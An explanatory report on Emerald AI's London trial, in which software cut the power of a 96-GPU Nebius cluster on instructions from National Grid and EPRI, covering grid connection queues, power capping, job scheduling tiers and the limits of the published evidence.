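# How Emerald Conductor adjusted GPU cluster power in the National Grid trial

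## The trial, its partners and the terms needed to follow it

Emerald Conductor is software that adjusts how a group of AI processors runs in response to requests from an electricity grid, so that they draw less power when the grid is short of it. Its maker, the start-up Emerald AI, tested it over five days in December 2025 at a new London data centre run by the cloud company Nebius. The software controlled a cluster of 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), which with their supporting equipment drew about 130 kW, roughly as much as 400 British homes. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage lines of England and Wales, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sent the cluster 22 instructions to change its power. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a white paper by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, reports that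 the cluster met all of the more than 200 power levels and ramp rates requested. It cut its power by as much as 40%, shed 30% within 40 seconds in an unannounced mock emergency, and held a smaller reduction for ten hours. The highest-priority computing jobs kept running at close to full speed.

### Why National Grid wanted the test

A power network has to carry the load at the hour of highest demand, which in Britain is typically on a winter evening. When a data centre asks for a connection, planners assume it will draw its full power in that hour. If the existing lines and substations cannot carry the total, the network company has to build more, and the data centre has to wait. For most of the year, however, the network has spare capacity. When National Grid announced its partnership with Emerald AI in September 2025, it argued that in many cases the existing grid could take new data centres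 if they temporarily reduced their power use at peak times. The company lacked confidence that they would do so.

The partners' two papers differ slightly on how binding the planners' assumption is. The white paper calls it a statutory requirement. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), the later technical paper on the trial, says only that planners "typically" assume full power, and attributes this to a lack of data on what large computing loads can do. The difference matters because a trial can supply missing data but cannot change a statute. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, is closer to the technical paper's view. Its *Connect Update* (2026) says the current rules do not, in principle, stop network companies from fitting a connection offer to a particular customer's needs.

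The wait for a grid connection has become a national problem. In *Our response to the recent surge in demand connection applications* (2025), Ofgem reported that contracted demand, meaning customers with an accepted place in the queue, grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. For comparison, peak demand across Great Britain was 45 GW. Nearly all of the growth in contracted demand was on the high-voltage transmission network, where it rose from 17 to 97 GW. Data centres made up about 73 GW of the total, across some 315 projects, according to Ofgem's *Curate* (2026).

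A newer figure, for data centres alone, is 75.8 GW across 373 projects, of which only 8.2 GW has a connection date by 2030. It comes from an Ofgem analysis of 7 December 2026, quoted by Campbell (2026) in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*, a statement from the campaign group Foxglove.

Much of this queue will probably never be built. Ofgem believes a material share of it is speculative, because a place costs little to obtain and hold, land with a grid connection sells for far more than land without, and developers hedge by applying for several sites at once. Between May 2024 and August 2025, at least 9 GW of projects in the transmission queue switched from batteries to data centres. Ofgem estimates that building the full 73 GW would cost £693 billion, close to a quarter of Britain's annual GDP. It hopes to deter speculative projects with a returnable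 deposit. Software like Emerald Conductor does not remove those projects from the queue, but it could help developers who are ready to build and are waiting for a grid connection.

### Firm connections, non-firm connections and paid flexibility

How much it could help them depends on the contract. The white paper describes three arrangements that accounts of the trial often treat as the same.

A *firm connection* entitles the customer to its full capacity at any time, including when the system is under stress or has lost a line or a power station. Most data centres apply for this type of connection.

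A *non-firm connection* lets the network company cut the customer's supply when the network is constrained. In return, the customer can usually connect sooner, because the company does not have to finish all the reinforcement first. The company can cut up to 100% of the customer's demand during faults, outages or heavy loading, and typically does not pay compensation.

*Paid flexibility* is a service that a customer with either sort of connection can sell. The customer promises a measurable reduction in power use under agreed conditions that set how fast it responds, how steeply it ramps, how much power it gives up, for how long and how many times a year. The buyer is typically the system operator, which balances supply and demand.

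The London cluster cut its power by at most 40%. A cut of that size could plausibly be sold in a flexibility market, but a non-firm contract can require a much larger one. A data centre with such a contract would still need batteries or generators for the worst cases, or its operator would have to be willing to shut it down. Planners could still benefit. If they could count on a 40% cut from a cluster like this one at the peak hour, they would have to provide for about 78 kW instead of 130 kW.

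Ofgem had not settled the matter by mid-2026. In June it wrote that non-firm agreements "may be a route to an earlier connection date", and reported that the industry wanted them to stay voluntary, with a clear path to a firm connection later. It was also looking at phased connections, whose capacity grows over several years, and at mandatory curtailment as a last resort during extreme stress. Developers object to compulsion because it makes a data centre harder to finance.

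### What the computers were doing

A *GPU cluster* is a group of linked GPUs that share computing jobs. A program called a scheduler decides where and when each job runs. A data centre's ability to reduce its power use depends on which jobs it is running, because some can be delayed much more than others.

*Training* builds an AI model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers after each step. It can take weeks. The software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the job's state, so that the job can stop and resume later. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data, usually on a smaller scale. *Inference* means running the finished model to answer requests. In live inference, a person or another program is waiting for the reply. Batch inference processes a collected set of requests, and a delay of a few hours matters little.

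Williams and colleagues explain that many training jobs can slow down for a time without affecting the final model's accuracy, whereas live inference needs steady performance. Emerald Conductor therefore caps the power of GPUs running jobs that can tolerate a slowdown, or pauses those jobs. Stakeholders similarly told Ofgem that a centre that trains AI models may be able to adjust its power use more easily than one that hosts ordinary cloud services.

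*Throughput* is the rate at which a job gets through its work, such as words or images processed per second. *Normalised throughput* measures how much power limits slow a job. It is the job's throughput as a share of its throughput without those limits, so a value of 0.9 means the job ran 10% slower. A *service-level agreement* (SLA) is a promise to a computing customer about speed or availability.

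On the grid side, a *dispatch event* is one instruction to change power, with its own size, notice, duration and ramps. A *ramp* is the change from one power level to another and the time allowed for it. A *power target* is any level or ramp rate the cluster must meet during an event. The London trial had 22 dispatch events and more than 200 power targets, or about nine per event. National Grid's press release, *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* (2026), reports more than 200 "grid events", and Williams and colleagues use a similar phrase in their introduction but later give the figure of 22. The correct count of instructions sent to the cluster is 22.

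### Who did what, and who had a stake

Emerald AI supplied the software and ran most of the experiment. It built the web portal that received the instructions, chose the test jobs with Nebius, collected the power readings and wrote the model that estimated the cluster's total draw. NVIDIA made the GPUs, and Nebius provided the cluster and the data centre. Nebius also supplied readings from its own meters on the equipment racks, which were the closest the trial came to an outside check on Emerald AI's numbers.

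The trial was part of DCFlex, a programme run by EPRI, which carries out research for the power industry. DCFlex is a multi-year effort with data centre operators, technology firms and grid companies to find out how far data centres can adjust to the grid. EPRI's *DCFlex* update on Europe describes the London trial as the programme's first live demonstration in the UK. EPRI and National Grid Electricity Transmission, the National Grid company that owns the lines, decided the timing and content of each instruction.

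The National Energy System Operator (NESO), not National Grid, balances the British electricity system. Atherton's *Exploring domestic flexibility for a smarter grid* describes NESO as the country's independent system planner and operator, established in October 2024. Its predecessor carried National Grid's name, and the white paper still confuses the two. In its September 2025 announcement, National Grid said it was "working closely" with NESO to manage growing demand. But NESO is not among the five partners National Grid listed in March 2026, and the white paper names nobody from NESO as an author or in its acknowledgements. The instructions came from National Grid, which owns the wires, and a research institute. NESO, whose control room would have to call on such a resource in a real shortage, seems to have had no part in the trial.

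Several of the partners stood to gain from a good result. Emerald AI sells the software. National Grid and NVIDIA each own part of Emerald AI through their venture capital arms, National Grid Partners and NVentures. Both took part in an $18 million funding round that Chowdhry (2025) reported in *Emerald AI* about a month before the trial. According to Fortune (2026), NVentures invested again in a $25 million round that closed on 31 March 2026, four weeks after the partners announced their results, and brought the total raised to $68 million. Mercom India's *Emerald AI Raises $150 Million Series A Funding at $1.05 Billion Valuation* reports that the company raised another $150 million in August 2026 at that valuation, from investors that again included NVIDIA. Steve Smith, who spoke for National Grid when the results came out, is both president of National Grid Partners and the group's chief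 strategy and regulation officer.

National Grid belongs to DCFlex through Ofgem's Network Innovation Allowance, the only source of public money involved. The allowance funds projects that might speed up decarbonisation or lower costs for consumers. National Grid disclosed its use of the allowance and its stake in Emerald AI in the notes to its press release, but gave no cost for the trial itself.

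The organisation that sent the test signals also owned part of the company under test, though this does not make the measurements wrong.

### In what sense the trial was live

The trial measured real drops in power on real hardware. The instructions came over the internet while the cluster was working, and the software had to act on them at once or within the notice period, without an operator. Emerald AI did not know in advance when the live instructions would arrive or how large a cut they would require, and some gave no notice.

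The partners tested the cluster by re-enacting past grid emergencies. One test replayed the loss of generation that followed a lightning strike in August 2019. Another replayed the surge in demand after the England–Germany football match at Euro 2020, when viewers got up and switched on their kettles. The trial tested whether the cluster could follow instructions. Its effect on the grid was too small to matter, since a 40% cut in the cluster's power came to about 52 kW, while the football surge was nearly 1 GW, some 19,000 times as large.

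The computing was staged as well. Williams and colleagues describe the cluster as "operating under production conditions", but according to the white paper, the site was still coming into service. Emerald AI and Nebius picked a set of representative jobs, mostly fine-tuning runs on publicly available models such as Meta's Llama, and a scheduler drew from the set at random to keep the GPUs busy. The software did not receive the schedule in advance, which made its task harder and more realistic. But because these were test jobs, the SLAs that the partners say they preserved were presumably thresholds set for the trial rather than promises to paying customers.

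### The published record

National Grid and Emerald AI announced their partnership in September 2025 and promised a live demonstration late that year. Before the demonstration took place, National Grid wrote in the announcement that it "will prove" that AI data centres can act as responsive partners to the network.

The press release and the white paper followed in March 2026. The white paper is the fullest account of the London tests. Thirteen of its 19 authors worked for Emerald AI, three for National Grid, two for Nebius and one for EPRI.

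The technical paper came out in June 2026. Of its 18 authors, 13 were again from Emerald AI and none were from Nebius. The paper covers the same five days in London in less detail, so its London results are not a second, independent measurement. It also reports an American experiment with the cloud company Oracle. A footnote lists the paper as submitted to the IEEE, the engineers' professional body and publisher, "for possible publication", so no journal had accepted it at that stage.

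National Grid later described the trial in its *Innovation Annual Summary 2025/26*, but called the 96 GPUs "96 AI clusters". The summary also reprints a statement that Smith made in March, attributing it to one of the company's engineers. Smith had said the trial showed that data centres could connect "without major new network capacity", but the summary omits those words. The shorter statement is more accurate, because nobody in the London trial tested how much new network capacity a flexible data centre would save. National Grid and EPRI are now studying that question in Project FLARE, for which National Grid lists £124,391 from another Ofgem programme, the Strategic Innovation Fund.

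## How Emerald Conductor turns a grid signal into lower GPU power

Williams and colleagues describe the London version of Emerald Conductor as having three main parts. A grid interface receives the instruction and converts it into power targets. An orchestration engine decides which computing jobs will slow down or wait. A power model estimates how much power the equipment racks are drawing and how much they would draw if the software made a change.

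Emerald AI has published only an outline of this design. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about an earlier version of the software, which ran on 256 older GPUs in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. It describes how Emerald AI handled several steps that the London papers do not explain, though the company may have changed its methods in the seven months between the two trials.

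### From a request to a limit in kilowatts

In London, staff at National Grid and EPRI entered each request in a web form with five fields: the notice period, the percentage cut, the time allowed for ramping down, the time allowed for ramping up, and the duration of the whole event. A grid signal can also state its target in kilowatts, according to the white paper by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. Two of the London requests, shown in Emerald AI's June 2026 slides, were for cuts of 30% and 40% with no notice and no ramp time, so the software had to reduce power as fast as it could.

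A commercial contract would narrow these choices. Mansi Shah, Emerald AI's head of product, told Construction Dive that the utility and the data centre agree on the terms in advance. The utility sets the largest cut it can request, the shortest notice it can give, how long an event lasts and how often it can call one. The data centre sets minimum power levels, or "hard floors", to protect its critical jobs and equipment.

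The grid interface converts the percentage into kilowatts. A 30% cut from 130 kW leaves 91 kW for the three 32-GPU racks. The limit depends on the baseline, the figure the cut is taken from. If the cluster were drawing 120 kW when the order came, a 30% cut would leave 84 kW measured from that draw, but 91 kW measured from its usual 130 kW. In Phoenix, the utilities measured the cut against the cluster's average base load. The London partners have not explained how they calculated the baseline.

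The ramp turns a single limit into a moving one. Suppose the cluster must cut a share *r* of its baseline power *P* over a ramp lasting *T* minutes. On a steady ramp, its limit *t* minutes after the start is:

limit = *P* × (1 − *r* × *t* / *T*)

The white paper's example of ramp limits is one minute to reach the target and five minutes to return to the baseline. For a 30% cut, the cluster would have to shed 39 kW in the first minute and could later add back no more than about 8 kW a minute. Without the slow return, waiting jobs might all restart together and push demand above its old level, which engineers call "snap back". The Phoenix utilities required the cluster to stay below its earlier baseline after each event.

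### Sorting jobs into flexibility tiers

The orchestration engine must next identify the running jobs. In London it did this through SLURM, a widely used open-source scheduler that gives each job a priority. The engine kept a live record of the active jobs, their GPUs and their priorities, and used the priorities to sort the jobs into *flexibility tiers*. A job's tier indicates how much it may be slowed down.

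Connecting to an ordinary scheduler was a step towards commercial use. In the Phoenix trial, the software controlled jobs through a training platform from the AI company Databricks, and Emerald AI had studied every job beforehand. NVIDIA's *Increasing Compute Density, Agentic and Physical AI* (2026), a set of slides for the Texas grid operator, lists scheduler integration and unknown workloads as additions in a second trial, held in Chicago before the London trial.

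Only the Phoenix paper gives numerical limits for the tiers. Each limit applies to a job's average throughput over three to six hours, so a job can reach its limit by running slowly throughout or by stopping for part of that period. The third column below shows the longest full stop each limit would allow in a six-hour period.

| Tier | Largest drop in average throughput | Equivalent full stop in six hours | Phoenix jobs in this tier |
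|---|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | None | Most inference jobs |
| Flex 1 | 10% | 36 minutes | One inference job |
| Flex 2 | 25% | 1 hour 30 minutes | Five fine-tuning jobs, one inference job |
| Flex 3 | 50% | 3 hours | All training from scratch, three fine-tuning jobs, one inference job |

Colangelo and colleagues chose these limits with advice from their industry partners. It is unknown whether the London tiers had the same limits. Some London events lasted up to ten hours, longer than the period the Phoenix limits covered, so at least the averaging period probably had to change.

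A job's priority shows how important it is, but only roughly indicates how the software can adjust it. Varun Sivaram, Emerald AI's chief executive, gave examples in an interview with the podcast Volts. A benchmarking run, which measures how fast a system is, becomes useless if the chips are slowed. A fine-tuning job can run slowly or wait. A live inference job can do neither, although another data centre may be able to take over its requests. In commercial deployments, customers therefore tag their own jobs, including whether the software may slow, pause or move each one. This relies on customers labelling their jobs honestly and correctly. Sivaram said that contracts would settle who pays when a job slows down against a customer's wishes.

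### Why a power cap saves electricity

The software's quickest control is the *power cap*, a limit on how much power a GPU may draw. In Phoenix, Conductor ran as one central program that wrote each new cap to a shared memory store. A small program on every server monitored the store and passed the cap to the GPUs through NVIDIA's standard management tool. Each GPU met the cap by lowering its clock frequency and voltage together, which is called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling.

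A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a tiny amount of capacitance, which takes energy in proportion to the square of the voltage. The clock frequency sets how many times a second this happens. The power that goes into switching, called dynamic power, is therefore roughly:

dynamic power ≈ *a* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

Here *C* is the chip's capacitance, *a* is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the frequency. A slower clock gives each transistor more time to switch, so the chip can work at a lower voltage. Because the voltage is squared, power falls faster than speed. If the frequency drops by 10% and the voltage by 5%, dynamic power drops by about 19%.

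As the power cap tightens, each further watt saved requires a larger cut in speed. This is because a GPU also draws static power, which leaks through the transistors whether or not they switch, and its voltage cannot go below a certain minimum. For example, a hypothetical GPU draws 1,000 W, of which 200 W is static. Lowering its clock by the first 10% and its voltage by 5% saves about 150 W. Once the voltage has reached its minimum, slowing the clock by a further 10% reduces only the frequency term, so dynamic power falls by 10% but total power falls by a smaller percentage than speed.

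Measurements on real chips fit a formula of a similar shape. *GridPilot* (2026), a research system that adjusts a supercomputer's power to suit the grid, uses one for NVIDIA's older V100 GPU. The formula adds a fixed idle power of 39 W per GPU to terms that grow with clock frequency, its square and the load on the chip. It needs no separate term for voltage because voltage changes with frequency. Its predictions were off by an average of 3.45% on measurements that weren't used to fit it.

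A power cap slows some jobs more than others, depending on what limits their speed. A job that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other GPUs loses less throughput when the clock slows. A cap has no effect if it is higher than the power the job already draws, such as an 800 W cap on a GPU drawing 600 W. Conductor therefore needs data on how each job responds before it can choose the right cap. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026) measures how throughput changes with power for individual training jobs.

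In most large training jobs, the GPUs work in step and exchange results after each round, so the slowest one sets the pace. If the software cuts their power unevenly, the GPU with the largest cut delays the others, which still draw some power while they wait. This would waste a good deal of computing, so *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) recommends sharing a cut equally within a job. To take 2,400 W from a job on eight GPUs, the operator would lower each one by 300 W. Emerald AI has not said whether Conductor follows this rule.

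### Pausing, delaying and shrinking jobs

Pausing a job saves far more power than capping it, because its GPUs fall to their idle draw. But a training job keeps its progress in GPU memory: the model's current weights, the optimizer state that guides the next update, and its place in the data. If the software stopped the job and released its GPUs without saving this progress first, it would be lost.

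A checkpoint saves a job's progress, but an interrupted job loses any work done since the last one. A job that saves every hour would lose half an hour of work on average if it stopped without warning, or eight GPU-hours on 16 GPUs. In Phoenix, Emerald AI avoided most of this loss by having the job write a new checkpoint just before it stopped, so the job lost only the time it took to save and reload the file.

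Colangelo and colleagues treat that time as negligible, since grid events are rare and training jobs often run for days or weeks. The assumption is weaker for the London jobs, some of which started and finished several times an hour. But short jobs also allow a simpler approach. When one ends, the software can delay the next one in the queue and leave the GPUs idle, without having to save any progress because the next job hasn't started.

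The Phoenix version could also resize a job by restarting it on fewer GPUs, which kept the job running while the remaining GPUs sat idle. Resizing, too, required a checkpoint, because the software had to stop the job and divide its work differently. Williams and colleagues mention resizing in their survey of what GPU clusters can do, but they list only capping, pausing and delaying as Conductor's actions in London.

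These differences probably affect the order in which the software acts. A cap takes effect almost at once and can be applied or removed without overhead, whereas a checkpoint takes time to write. When an order arrives with no notice, it makes sense to cap first, then pause jobs if the caps fall short. With several minutes' notice, the software can save and stop the most flexible jobs before the ramp begins. The partners have not published how much each control contributed to the power reductions in London.

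Sivaram told Volts that Conductor can also draw on batteries, generators and cooling systems. The published account of the London trial describes only changes to computing.

### Greedy and Fair ways to share the slowdown

Sivaram told Latitude Media that Conductor's task is a dual optimisation, in which it has to keep the cluster under the limit set by the grid and keep every job within the slowdown its user accepted. In the Phoenix version, a separate program called the Emerald Simulator worked on this problem. According to slides by Emerald AI (2025), when a grid signal came in, the Simulator tried many combinations of controls to find the one that best preserved the customers' service. Conductor then applied that combination.

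Colangelo and colleagues tested two rules for sharing the slowdown among jobs. The *Greedy* rule slows the most flexible jobs as much as it can before slowing the next tier, so that few jobs are affected. The *Fair* rule spreads the slowdown over all jobs. The paper defines this rule in two slightly different ways, once as distributing the slowdown "more evenly" across jobs and once as making each job's share proportional to what its tier allows.

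In a hypothetical case, three jobs of equal size are in tiers Flex 1, Flex 2 and Flex 3, and a grid order requires slowdowns that add up to 42.5 percentage points. Under Greedy, the Flex 3 job slows by 42.5% and the other two run at full speed. Under the proportional version of Fair, each job uses half its allowance, so the jobs slow by 5%, 12.5% and 25%.

In Phoenix, Fair sharing with caps alone gave the highest average throughput, while Greedy sharing with pauses disturbed the fewest jobs. Colangelo and colleagues attribute the high throughput to the fine steps in which software can adjust a cap. The result also fits the physics of capping, since several shallow caps slow jobs less than one deep cap that saves the same power. The researchers considered Fair sharing with both caps and pauses the best compromise between throughput and the number of jobs affected. Among the options without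 caps, Fair sharing with a mix of pausing jobs and giving them fewer GPUs had the highest average throughput.

These rules come from the Phoenix paper. The partners don't state in either London paper which rule Conductor followed. Williams and colleagues write only that it capped or delayed lower-priority jobs first. That could describe Greedy or the proportional version of Fair, which takes most from the most flexible jobs.

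Under Greedy, a customer who accepts a Flex 3 label for a lower price would bear almost all of every small cut, while Flex 1 customers would rarely notice one. Under Fair, everyone except Flex 0 customers would lose a little each time.

### Estimating what the racks draw

The grid's limit applies to the whole cluster, but the GPUs report only their own power. The racks also contain ordinary processors (CPUs), network equipment and storage. In London, Emerald AI built a model that estimated total rack power by adding the power used by this other equipment to the GPU readings.

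The model was necessary because Nebius's rack meters were too slow to guide a rapid power cut. They gave a reading every 20 seconds or every minute, whereas the GPUs reported about once a second. During a cut that had to happen within 40 seconds, a controller that relied on the meters would have received two or three readings at most. Emerald AI used the meter data to train the model and check its estimates. It has not published the model's equation or the size of the overhead.

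Steve Smith of National Grid considered the wider measurement an advance on the American trials. In *Blowing Off Steam*, NVIDIA's blog post about the trial, he said that the partners had tested the CPUs and surrounding equipment as well as the GPUs. The Phoenix researchers had measured only GPU power. However, the London papers list no direct control over CPUs, network equipment or storage, so their power would fall only as a side effect, for example when a paused job stops using its CPUs. The GPUs therefore have to make up for whatever the rest of the rack continues to draw.

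The software then compares the estimate with the limit and corrects the difference. If the limit is 91 kW and the estimate is 94 kW, it has to cut another 3 kW by tightening caps or stopping a job. If the estimate is 87 kW, it can loosen some caps to let the jobs run faster. Engineers call this closed-loop control, because the result of each action feeds into the next decision.

The estimate also has to allow for faulty equipment. Sivaram told Volts that GPU servers often fail or report wrongly, and that in one trial the power readings arrived only every 15 minutes. His interviewer, David Roberts, said that in Oregon, Emerald AI's software counted any server it could not reach or measure as running at full power, and cut the others' power further to compensate.

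### How the software learns a job's power signature

A controller that only reacts to power readings can't correct a sudden increase until the cluster has already exceeded its limit. Suppose the cluster is drawing 90 kW under a 91 kW limit when SLURM starts a job on eight idle GPUs. If each GPU rises from 150 W to 1,100 W, the cluster's draw increases by 7.6 kW, to almost 98 kW. A reactive controller would detect the breach in the next readings, then tighten the caps and check again.

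To avoid this, Conductor builds up a library of *power signatures*. A signature records how much power a type of job draws and how that changes when Conductor caps or pauses the job. In Phoenix, Emerald AI obtained this information by running each job before the trial. It could not do this in London because the jobs came in random order and the software did not have the schedule. Instead, each time the software capped or paused a job, it compared the power before and after and adjusted its prediction for jobs of that type.

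When a familiar type of job appears in the scheduler, the software can then predict its power use before measuring it. In the example above, it could give the new job a lower cap from the start or tighten the caps on other flexible jobs to make room. The white paper describes this as a shift from reactive control to "proactive, model-driven management" and reports, without giving figures, that predictions also improved for jobs that were new to the software.

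Signatures may also help identify a job. Sivaram told Latitude Media that training and inference produce different patterns in a data centre's power use. During training, power dips suddenly when all the GPUs stop together to save a checkpoint, while during inference it tends to be smoother and to vary with users' daily activity. Emerald AI was training an AI model to tell workloads apart from these patterns, which would be useful where a cloud company does not know what its customers are running.

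Power predictions still need correction. In Phoenix, where Emerald AI had studied every job in advance, the Simulator's predictions were typically off by about 4.5% of average power. On a 130 kW cluster, that error would be nearly 6 kW, enough to break a limit. *GridPilot* also combines prediction with correction. A fast inner loop holds each GPU to its cap, and a slower outer loop forecasts the next value from the last four. The London partners say Conductor uses both prediction and feedback, but they have not published how often it recalculates or how large a safety margin it keeps.

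### An illustration: sharing out a 30% cut

Even a moderate order to cut power can severely affect the jobs whose power is reduced, as the example below shows. Its figures are invented, except for the 130 kW total.

A grid request for a 30% cut means the cluster has to go from 130 kW to 91 kW. Suppose CPUs, network equipment and storage use 20 kW that cannot be reduced, and protected jobs use another 40 kW. The entire 39 kW cut then has to come from the flexible jobs, which use the remaining 70 kW. Their power falls to 31 kW, a cut of 56%. If all 96 GPUs normally draw the same power, about 61 of them are running flexible jobs, and each drops from roughly 1,150 W to 510 W on average.

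In general, let *P* be the cluster's baseline power, *r* the share that the grid wants cut, *O* the overhead that cannot fall and *H* the power of the protected jobs. The flexible jobs then have to cut this share of their own power:

flexible cut = *r* × *P* / (*P* − *O* − *H*)

How much power the flexible jobs must give up therefore depends on the mix of jobs as well as the size of the order. In one of the four sets of jobs in Phoenix, no job was in the Flex 0 tier, while in another, Flex 0 jobs occupied 14 of the 32 servers. If every server drew the same power, a 25% cut in total GPU power would have required cutting the flexible jobs' power by 25% in the first set and 44% in the second.

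Caps can deliver the flexible cut only down to a certain point. Let *m* be the lowest power that the flexible GPUs can reach under caps, as a share of their normal draw. Caps alone are enough as long as:

*r* × *P* / (*P* − *O* − *H*) ≤ 1 − *m*

Suppose *m* is 50%. In the example, caps could then save at most 35 kW, or 27% of the cluster's power. The 30% order requires 39 kW, so the software has to pause some jobs too. If a paused GPU still draws 15% of its normal power, the software must pause jobs that account for at least about 16% of the flexible load and cap the rest at half power. A 40% order would require cutting the flexible jobs' power to 18 kW, so the software would have to pause about 69% of the flexible load.

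Even with every flexible job paused, the cluster would still draw 70.5 kW, made up of 20 kW of overhead, 40 kW for the protected jobs and 10.5 kW for the idle GPUs. Pausing could therefore cut power by at most about 46%. To cut further, the operator would have to slow the protected jobs, move them to another site, switch equipment off or use a battery.

Other systems have the same problem. *PowerSlider* (2026) describes a system that serves language models under a changing power limit and can slow its GPUs from 1,410 MHz to as little as 210 MHz. When the cluster is busy and the limit is very low, even the lowest speed does not save enough power, so the system moves the remaining work onto fewer GPUs.

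The tiers' throughput limits may restrict a power cut before the hardware does. A job in Flex 3 may lose half its throughput on average, so the software can pause it for three hours out of six but not for all six. In the 40% example, the software would have to pause some jobs while others caught up during a long event, and it might run out of jobs it could still pause within their limits. A faulty server would make this worse. If eight of the flexible GPUs stopped responding during the 30% cut and the software assumed they were at full power, the remaining flexible jobs would have to cut their power by 64% instead of 56%.

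## How the London trial was run and measured

The London cluster had no paying customers during the tests. EPRI's programme summary, *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, describes the trial under the heading "In-production Tests" but states that the cluster was out of active production at the time.

### The jobs on the cluster

The partners' white paper names five openly available models, all of which the cluster was fine-tuning.

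| Model | Developer | Main uses | Fine-tuning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 20B | OpenAI | Reasoning and multi-step tasks | Supervised, all parameters |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | Meta | Dialogue and writing code | Supervised, and direct preference optimisation |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Meta | Understanding text and images | Supervised, all parameters |
| Qwen 2.5-7B VL | Alibaba Cloud | Analysing text, charts, images and video | Supervised, all parameters |

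The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. For Llama 4 Scout, the number includes only the parameters in use at any one time. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

These jobs were realistic but covered a narrow range. The Phoenix trial also included training from scratch, and Colangelo and colleagues found that those jobs lost more speed under moderate power caps than fine-tuning did. Unlike the Phoenix paper, the London papers have no table of each job's tier and number of servers, so an outsider cannot work out how much of the cluster's power went to protected jobs.

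Whenever enough GPUs were free, the scheduler started another randomly chosen job without warning Conductor, so the cluster's power moved up and down even when nobody had asked for a change. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300*, measured such swings on 16 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Each GPU drew 940 to 1,040 W while computing, about 190 W while the job saved a checkpoint, and 135 W when idle. A normal checkpoint took up to about two minutes. At those power levels, if a 16-GPU job in London had stopped to save a checkpoint, the cluster's power would have fallen by roughly 13 kW, or 10%.

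These swings made the controller's task harder. They also make a single fast drop harder to interpret, because part of it could have been chance, though chance cannot explain a reduction that lasted for hours.

The random draw sometimes left Conductor with few low-priority jobs to slow. In Cleaning Up's *Can We Stop Data Centres Breaking The Grid?* (2026), a podcast interview, Varun Sivaram said that at one point in a long test only high-priority jobs were running, so the software had to slow one of them. He said that priorities run from 0 to 100. Customers would normally set them, but Emerald AI and Nebius presumably did so in the London trial.

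### No evidence on live services

The white paper lists only training jobs. Williams and colleagues add "batch inference pipelines", without naming the models or saying how much of the cluster the pipelines used. Neither paper lists live inference.

The white paper nevertheless claims that high-priority jobs ran "without latency spikes" during the football replay. Latency is the time a user waits for an answer. Nobody waits for individual answers from a fine-tuning job, and the partners report only throughput as a performance measure for London. The trial therefore provides no evidence that a chatbot would keep replying at its normal speed while its cluster cut power.

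It does suggest that an operator could protect a chatbot by leaving its GPUs alone and slowing other jobs, as Conductor did for real-time inference in Phoenix. But a data centre that mainly answers live requests may not have enough other jobs to slow.

### How the grid partners sent their orders

National Grid and EPRI set the notice, depth, ramps and duration of each order through Emerald AI's web portal. In the podcast, Steve Smith of National Grid said the partners had taken "nine or 10 operational scenarios" from the control room and scaled them down to the size of the cluster.

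EPRI designed the tests using Flex MOSAIC, its scheme for sorting large electricity users into five classes of flexibility. The classes depend on factors such as how much notice a user needs and how long it can hold a reduction. EPRI published the scheme in March 2026, three months after the trial, and reports that the London tests helped shape it. At the time of the trial, it was therefore not an established standard that the cluster could pass or fail.

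The surprise orders came with no notice and no ramp time. The people who sent them apparently did not know which jobs were running, so they could not choose a time when the orders would be easy to follow. Sivaram said one arrived overnight while his team was asleep. In another test, the grid partners sent four orders within ten hours.

According to the white paper, Emerald AI had no prior knowledge of any of the events, yet the paper describes only some of them as surprises and does not give the number of those. Emerald AI had built the portal, so it knew what kinds of order could arrive. It is unclear whether the company had rehearsed the football and lightning scenarios.

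### Twenty-two events, more than 200 targets

In its press release, National Grid counted the trial's 200-plus power targets as events, although there were only 22 events. Others copied the mistake, including Adshead in the Computer Weekly article *National Grid, Nebius and Emerald hail datacentre power throttling* and NVIDIA in the customer case study *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity*. On the podcast, Sivaram correctly called them "200 different power targets".

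A simple event contains about three targets (the ramp down, the reduced level and the ramp up), so 22 such events would produce about 66. Most of the others probably came from tests in which the target kept changing. In one, the cluster followed a signal that was based on the carbon emissions of Britain's electricity and changed every five minutes. At 12 targets an hour, about 11 hours of this test would account for the remaining 134. Some may also have come from the football replay, in which the cluster followed a demand curve.

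The difference affects how much confidence to place in the perfect score. If every event had the same independent chance of failure, 22 successes out of 22 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13% at the 95% confidence level, and 200 out of 200 with a rate of up to 1.5%. But successive targets in the same test are not independent, because the cluster meets them with much the same jobs and the same power model, so the trial is closer to 22 tests of reliability than to 200.

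### Fast GPU readings and slow rack meters

Emerald AI's power model combined GPU readings, taken about once a second, with Nebius's rack-meter readings, taken every 20 seconds or every minute. The GPU readings missed a substantial part of the total. Kim and colleagues give their GPUs' rated maximum as 1,100 W, and 96 GPUs at that rating would draw 106 kW, leaving at least 24 kW of the 130 kW for other equipment. At the power they measured during fine-tuning, 30 to 40 kW would be left. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found a similar gap on a single server, where starting a job raised wall power by 349 W but the GPU's own reading by only 270 W.

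The GPU sensors also have errors. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) checked more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, some against an external meter. They found errors of about ±5%, where NVIDIA had promised 5 W. On two data-centre models, the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled power for only a quarter of the running time. These tests predate the Blackwell Ultra chips used in London, so the figures may not apply to them.

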